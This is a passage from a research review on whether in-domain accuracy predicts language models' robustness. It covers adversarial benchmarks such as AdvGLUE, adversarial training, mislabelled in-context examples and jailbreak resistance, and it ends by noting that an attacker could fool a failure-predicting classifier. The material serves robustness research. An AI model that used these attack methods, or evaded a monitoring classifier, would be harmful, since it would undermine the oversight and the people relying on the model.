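Boglioni and colleagues measured how far accuracy on each test set was above or below what in-domain accuracy predicted at many points during fine-tuning. They then checked whether models that beat the prediction on one test set also beat it on another. The relationship was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, with no consistent pattern across models. Doing better than predicted on one kind of new text is therefore weak evidence that a model will do so on another, even when both are natural.

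### Few examples against full data

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether few-shot training does well on natural text and badly on adversarial text. They fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion weights on either a handful of examples (5-shot) or the full dataset, and neither version needs a new layer. Each task has one adversarial test set and two others. The drops below are calculated from the published scores.

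| Task | Training | In-domain score | Average drop on other sets | Drop on adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5-shot | 66.7 | 19% | 36% |
| Sentiment | full | 90.6 | 31% | 44% |
| Toxic comments | 5-shot | 66.1 | 15% | 35% |
| Toxic comments | full | 86.3 | 23% | 30% |
| Question answering | 5-shot | 57.7 | 64% | 59% |
| Question answering | full | 94.4 | 46% | 39% |

Few-shot training loses less performance on both natural and adversarial text in sentiment analysis, and more on both in question answering. The contrast that Nookala and colleagues describe appears only for toxic comments. This comparison excludes natural language inference because the 5-shot model did no better than guessing on MNLI.

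The toxic-comment result is also doubtful. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, one model scored 10.6% on ordinary comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, the adversarial set, while another scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores on each set add up to about 100%, which suggests that the first model labeled almost every comment toxic and the second almost none. If so, about a tenth of the ordinary comments are toxic, compared with about four-fifths of AdvCivil. A model that answers "toxic" more often would then lose accuracy on the ordinary comments and gain it on AdvCivil, regardless of its robustness.

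The same imbalance may explain why accuracy on AdvCivil fell as in-domain accuracy rose when Yuan and colleagues varied T5's size, training data and training time. They suggest that the models came to rely more on shortcuts, which the attacks removed. But a change in how often the models answered "toxic" could produce the same decline. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes a similar artefact, in which classifiers that gave every input the same label created a false relationship between accuracy on old and new data.

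Most of their other results depended more on the task than on whether the text was adversarial. In sentiment analysis, accuracy on all three new test sets, including an adversarial one, rose linearly with in-domain accuracy. In question answering, accuracy on the new sets rose slowly at first and then faster, whether the text was natural or adversarial. In natural language inference, it tended to fall before rising, but on ANLI it stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected by chance.

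### Where the line holds and where it breaks

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models and tested them on commonly used combinations of training and test data. In 14 combinations with a natural shift, at least one model was over 90% accurate in-domain and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. On PAWS, an adversarial paraphrase dataset, the best score among models with at least 85% in-domain accuracy was only 50.9%, 42 points below that model's in-domain accuracy. But most natural shifts in paraphrase detection and fact-checking also caused losses of more than 3 points, and sentiment was one of the easier tasks.

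*GLUE-X* (2022) reports a linear relationship between average accuracy on GLUE-type tasks and average accuracy on data from other sources, but the relationship is extremely weak for QQP, a paraphrase detection task. In-domain accuracy may therefore predict adversarial accuracy poorly on QQP partly because of the task itself.

Rewording a question without trying to cause errors falls between a natural shift and an attack. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used a language model to paraphrase the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models. Average accuracy fell from about 59% to 54%, but the models' order hardly changed. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked the same way by both tests minus the share ranked in opposite ways, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. It was 0.47 for the ten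 fully fine-tuned models on AdvGLUE. This comparison favors the paraphrase test because its models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, which made them much easier to rank.

Improvements on the training distribution can also carry over to harder problems. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) tests a method for choosing fine-tuning settings on mathematics problems. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the settings that did better on the training distribution also did better on all four sets of harder competition problems. For three other models, the settings differed by no more than a point on both kinds of problem in most comparisons.

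Other natural shifts can remove most of an in-domain advantage. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained small classifiers on language models' internal vectors to grade language learners' proficiency. On texts from other collections, the classifiers' agreement with the correct grades fell by 37.9%, and their lead in agreement over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The classifiers seem to have learned clues such as a text's topic or language, which no longer indicated proficiency in the new collections.

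## Does the pattern hold for large language models that are prompted or fine-tuned today?

In-domain accuracy is still a weak guide to robustness in larger models. More capable models usually score higher on fixed adversarial test sets, but models with nearly the same in-domain accuracy can differ widely in how well they withstand attacks tailored to each model. Most of the evidence from tailored attacks comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and there appear to be no published AdvGLUE scores for the leading commercial models of late 2026.

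### ChatGPT on AdvGLUE

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and nine other models on AdvGLUE's public development set and part of ANLI. The large text generators received an instruction but no worked examples. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of adversarial examples a model gets wrong, as the 50% score for random guessing on the two-label tasks shows. The table converts this rate to percent accuracy and gives model sizes as the paper lists them.

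| Model | Weights | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 435 million | 33.1 | 60.3 | 35.5 | 53.4 | 39.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 51.3 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 33.5 |
| OPT | 66 billion | 52.4 | 46.1 | 39.7 | 47.3 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 51.3 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 33.5 |
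| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 55.4 | 44.9 | 55.4 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 37.1 |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 60.1 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 44.7 |

Size alone did little to improve these models' scores. BLOOM has about 30 times as many weights as GPT-J, yet their scores are identical on all six sets. Both score 41.0% on QQP, the same as a program that labels every pair of questions equivalent. Unless the matching rows are a copying error, the two models probably gave every text the same label, so they had no real ability for the attacks to reduce.

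ChatGPT averaged 70% on the five AdvGLUE tasks. Few-shot ALBERT averaged 60% with iPET and 54% with LM-BFF on the same tasks, and probably on the same examples. ChatGPT scored lower than iPET on film reviews, at 60.1% to 65.9%, but the margin of error is about 8 points because there were only 148 reviews.

The main results include no scores on unaltered GLUE sentences, so they can't show how much accuracy ChatGPT lost. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the test examples in training, since both GLUE and AdvGLUE's development set were public by 2021.

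One comparison with natural text is possible. On product reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart, DeBERTa and ChatGPT tied with an F1 of 60.6. On AdvGLUE's film reviews, ChatGPT scored 60%, while DeBERTa scored 33%, which is far below chance. DeBERTa descends from BERT, one of the models that AdvGLUE's examples had to fool, so it may share the errors those examples target.

### Do examples made against BERT still test newer models?

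AdvGLUE may miss weaknesses that newer models have but BERT and RoBERTa don't. AdvGLUE++, a later benchmark, reduces this problem because its examples come from word-level attacks on the early chat models Alpaca, Vicuna and Stable Vicuna.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely scores on both benchmarks follow general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score, in three steps:

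1. They collected each model's results on 12 general benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They put the results on a common scale, so that each benchmark had the same average and spread.
3. They found the weighted sum of results that differed most between models, which accounted for 71% of the variation.

They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each adversarial benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means both measures rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

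| Test | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Unaltered GLUE, same tasks | 0.62 | not given |

General ability predicts accuracy on AdvGLUE about as well as on ordinary GLUE text. Ren and colleagues conclude that the attacks do little to weaken the link between general ability and scores on these benchmarks. The correlation is weaker for AdvGLUE++, as would be expected if examples made against chat models expose weaknesses that greater ability doesn't remove. But with 26 models, the correlations are too uncertain to establish that AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ differ in this respect.

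These correlations test something slightly different from whether in-domain accuracy predicts robustness. They relate the ability score, which comes from other tasks, to the ranking of models by adversarial accuracy, not to how much accuracy each model loses. The models also range from a Qwen chat model with half a billion weights to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range makes any ranking easier to predict. Among the eight stronger encoders on AdvGLUE, which had similar in-domain accuracy, the correlation was close to zero.

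Researchers still use AdvGLUE-type tests. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests compressed language models on AdvGLUE++ and measures robustness as the absolute drop in accuracy from original to altered text. A model that compression has reduced to guessing can look robust by this measure, because its accuracy is near chance on both texts.

The pattern is different for attacks that seek harmful output from chat models. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to these attacks had a weak negative correlation with general ability, between −0.28 and −0.43. Niloy (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found no statistically significant link between size and resistance in seven open models, although only a very strong link would be detectable with so few models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that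 resistance didn't rise steadily with each new version of Anthropic's models.

### Robustness that in-domain accuracy doesn't register

Running attacks directly on fine-tuned classifiers avoids the problem of outdated examples. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models seemed to withstand their attacks better on film reviews, even though in-domain accuracy was only slightly higher for the 14-billion-parameter model (96.5%) than for the 0.5-billion-parameter model (95.0%).

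The attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computing power, with no obvious plateau. A model's adversarial accuracy therefore depends on how much computing power the attacker uses, and any prediction of it from in-domain accuracy has to specify that amount.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attack. In each round, they attacked the current version of a model, added 200 of the attempts, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and unaltered texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, so a developer who checked only accuracy could have missed a drop of more than 70 points in the attack success rate.

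Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more computation to reach the same level of robustness. They were also more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training against text added at the end of the input, they kept most of their protection when the text appeared a little earlier, but no model reliably kept it when the text appeared at the beginning. So even robustness measured against one attack may not predict robustness to another.

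On spam, the attacker also had the advantage at every model size. If both sides doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest it might eventually reverse if the trend continues.

### Further fine-tuning and model size

Turbal and colleagues test more directly whether accuracy and robustness change together. They first trained their classifiers on a related task, and the table shows the resulting changes in percentage points, averaged over hate speech, political bias and gender bias.

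| Model | Weights | Change in in-domain accuracy | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | +0.1 | +6.4 |
| BERT (large) | 340 million | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | +0.1 | +7.6 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 355 million | +0.7 | +4.1 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | +1.2 | +4.9 |
| GPT-2 (medium) | 345 million | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| GPT-2 (large) | 762 million | +0.1 | +0.6 |
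| GPT-2 XL, with LoRA | 1.5 billion | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma, with LoRA | 2 billion | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Phi-2, with LoRA | 2.7 billion | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Among the fully fine-tuned models, the extra training did less harm to the larger models in each family. In-domain accuracy is a poor predictor of this harm. With an average accuracy gain of 0.1 points, attack success rose by 0.6 points for the largest fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and by 7.6 points for the smaller RoBERTa.

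The LoRA averages combine changes in opposite directions. On political bias, attack success fell by 8 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Gemma, but it rose for both models on the other two tasks. Those two falls started from the highest success rates in the experiment, 59% and 68%, so some of the improvement may be chance. The experiment used LoRA only for the three largest models, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the training method.

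Sequential training can also lower in-domain accuracy without lowering accuracy under attack. When Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, its accuracy on hate speech fell from 78% to 70%, but its accuracy under one of the attacks hardly changed (54% to 55%).

### In-context learning from wrong labels

In-context learning lets an attacker alter the worked examples in the model's input as well as the text to classify. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by mislabelling some of these examples. The models classified texts as safe or unsafe in one task and film reviews from SST-2 in the other.

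Robustness here means the largest share of wrong labels at which a model stayed above 70% accuracy, averaged over three random seeds. Across all 21 models, this share correlated with in-domain accuracy at 0.90. Models with in-domain accuracy below 70% showed almost no robustness.

Much of this result follows from the definition. A model that scores 65% with correct labels fails the 70% test, so it can't tolerate any wrong ones. Models that pass 70% better show whether accuracy predicts the degree of robustness. The table gives results for ten of them on the safety task with four worked examples. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, divides the distance between in-domain accuracy and 70% by the share of wrong labels the model tolerates.

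| Model | Weights | In-domain accuracy | Tolerated share of wrong labels | Approximate points lost per 10% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 84% | 37% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 97% | 40% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 100% | 60% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 98% | 57% | 4.9 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111 million | 74% | 13% | 3.1 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 256 million | 85% | 27% | 5.6 |
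| Cerebras-GPT | 590 million | 92% | 30% | 7.3 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 1.3 billion | 88% | 20% | 9.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 96% | 31% | 8.4 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 71% | 22% | 0.5 |

The correlation between in-domain accuracy and tolerated share is 0.77 for these ten models, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. But this correlation is partly built in too. Suppose that a model's accuracy a falls at a steady rate s as the share of wrong labels rises. It then crosses the threshold at

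tolerated share = (a − 0.70) / s.

Even if every model lost accuracy at the same rate, the more accurate ones would tolerate more wrong labels because they start further above 70%. The last column gives no sign that the more accurate models lost accuracy more slowly. Models with similar in-domain accuracy also differ considerably in how many wrong labels they tolerate. Pythia with 1.4 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion are within 2 points of each other in-domain, but Pythia tolerates 31% wrong labels and Qwen2.5 tolerates 57%.

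A high tolerance for wrong labels isn't always a sign of robust learning. On film reviews, the smallest Qwen2.5 model tolerated 60% wrong labels, the same share as the best model on the safety task. Zhang and colleagues call this pseudo-robustness, because the small model could already classify sentiment without relying on its examples. The reported 60% also exceeds 50%, the largest share of labels that the experiment was supposed to change, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

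### Is accuracy a precondition or a predictor?

These results suggest that a model needs in-domain accuracy to be usefully robust, but that this accuracy only weakly predicts how robust it is. A model that can't do a task on ordinary text, such as BLOOM on AdvGLUE, has no useful accuracy for an attack to reduce. Models that can do the task can have the same in-domain accuracy and still lose very different amounts of it under attack, as with the Qwen2.5 and Pythia models above.

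Zhang and colleagues' theory separates the two in a similar way. For a simplified transformer that learns a numerical task from N examples, they prove that

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ · ρ · √(d / m) + C₂ · ρ² / √N + a small term.

Here ρ is how far an attacker can shift the task, d is the number of input features, m measures the width of the model's attention component, N is the number of examples, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. The guaranteed limit on the additional loss depends on the strength of the attack, the model's capacity and the number of examples. It covers only the additional loss, so a model with a high ordinary error has a poor guarantee whatever its size. The shift a model can tolerate grows with √m, so doubling it takes four times the width.

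The theorem gives only a limit on the error, and changing labels in a prompt only roughly matches the attack it describes. The experiments also don't show a steady benefit from model size. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 tolerated slightly more wrong labels than the 7-billion-parameter version, and with eight examples the gap grew to 12 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model having more layers.

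The precondition view also has a limit, because ability helps to predict the final score across a wide range of models. Ren and colleagues found that more able models tend to have higher accuracy on AdvGLUE. But among models that can already do the task, it remains hard to predict how much accuracy each will lose under attack.

### A trade-off that unlimited data doesn't remove

When a model learns from examples in its input, better in-domain performance can even come with lower robustness. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer with numerical inputs. The model is given unaltered examples with correct labels, then classifies a new input that an attacker has shifted.

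Kumano compares ordinary pretraining with pretraining on attacked inputs. Given enough layers, pretraining on attacked inputs brings the error under attack as close as desired to the lowest any classifier could achieve, even on new tasks from the same family. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of pretraining tasks and N the number of examples in the input. Ordinary pretraining generally leaves a gap even when both numbers are infinite. However, pretraining on attacked inputs can lower in-domain accuracy, even with unlimited data.

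As in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, the most accurate classifier can rely on faint features that an attacker can easily shift. Let μᵢ be the average strength with which feature i points to the correct label, and λᵢ its variance. If the features vary independently, the best classifier under attack gives feature i the weight

μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ),

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's power. At τ = 0, a faint feature can receive a huge weight if it varies very little.

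In an invented example that shows the size of the effect, one feature has an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has an average strength of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker can move the pair by a total distance of 0.1, which makes τ about 0.037.

| Classifier | Weight of the faint feature relative to the strong one | In-domain accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
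|---|---|---|---|
| Best on unaltered inputs | 40 | 98.7% | 67.2% |
| Best under attack | 2.7 | 89.5% | 83.5% |

Someone choosing by in-domain accuracy would pick the classifier that does 16 points worse under attack. This conflict disappears if both features have the same variance, because τ then reduces both weights by the same factor, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions.

Kumano also finds that robust learning needs more examples. Coming within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error takes one example on ordinary inputs but a number proportional to √d on attacked ones, where d is the number of features. In-domain accuracy can therefore level off while robustness can still improve. LM-BFF showed a similar pattern on film reviews as K rose from 64 to 256, although Kumano's theorem doesn't cover that kind of training.

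Kumano tested a more realistic transformer on images. On Caltech-256, pretraining on adversarial inputs lowered in-domain accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, in-domain accuracy fell further, from 77.4% to 67.0%, and accuracy under attack rose less, from 27.6% to 52.8%.

Howe and colleagues' text classifiers usually did not lose accuracy on unattacked inputs when they were trained on attacked examples. Whether the trade-off between accuracy and robustness occurs therefore depends on the task and its features, and Kumano's theorem gives no estimate of how common it is in language tasks.

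### Accidental errors and rewording

Typing errors, missing words and layout changes also lower accuracy, but they are a milder test than an attack because nobody selects the changes that do the most damage. Jin and colleagues compared random and targeted word changes and found that the difference can be large.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) randomly damaged science questions, common-sense questions and reading passages, leaving the answer choices and the answer intact. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 4. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting words or replacing them with words such as "the" did the most harm, scrambling their spelling did less, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. Accuracy fell more on questions about a passage than on the other tasks.

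As with attacks, training on damaged inputs can change robustness without affecting in-domain accuracy. Garg and Beck trained a small transformer to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Its accuracy initially fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were wrong or missing. After further training on moderately damaged sequences, its accuracy didn't fall to 50% until 90% of the numbers were damaged, and it showed no measurable loss on intact sequences.

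Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied how typing errors and format changes in prompts affect three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They selected tasks on which a model scored at least 70% on the original prompts and lost more than 1% when the prompts changed. Because of this selection, their results can't show how often such losses occur. On some tasks they didn't select, the changes improved performance.

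They trace part of the loss to a consistent shift in the model's scores. Suppose that a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and that typing errors lower the score by 0.5 on average. Many texts with original scores between 0 and 0.5 will then switch to "no". Let M(x) be the model's score for a text x. The remedy is to use

M*(x) = M(x) − b,

with b set to −0.5 in this example, which moves the scores back up. In-domain accuracy can't reveal the shift because it appears only when the text changes. Nor does a single correction always help. If the errors lower the scores of "yes" texts and raise those of "no" texts, no constant can repair both.

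This targeted correction is meant to address the mixed record of ordinary fine-tuning. According to Zhou and colleagues, Seleznyov and colleagues (2025) tested LoRA on 52 tasks and found that it did not consistently improve robustness to harmless prompt changes, even when the training data included varied prompts.

A model's internal vectors can predict its failures more specifically than its average accuracy can. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the vectors that a model computes in its first layers for a damaged prompt. When given one prompt that led to a wrong answer and one that didn't, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the prompt with the wrong answer in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk would catch about 26% of the failures. Garg and Beck tested this on random damage, but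 an attacker who knew about the classifier could look for changes that cause an error while keeping the predicted risk low.
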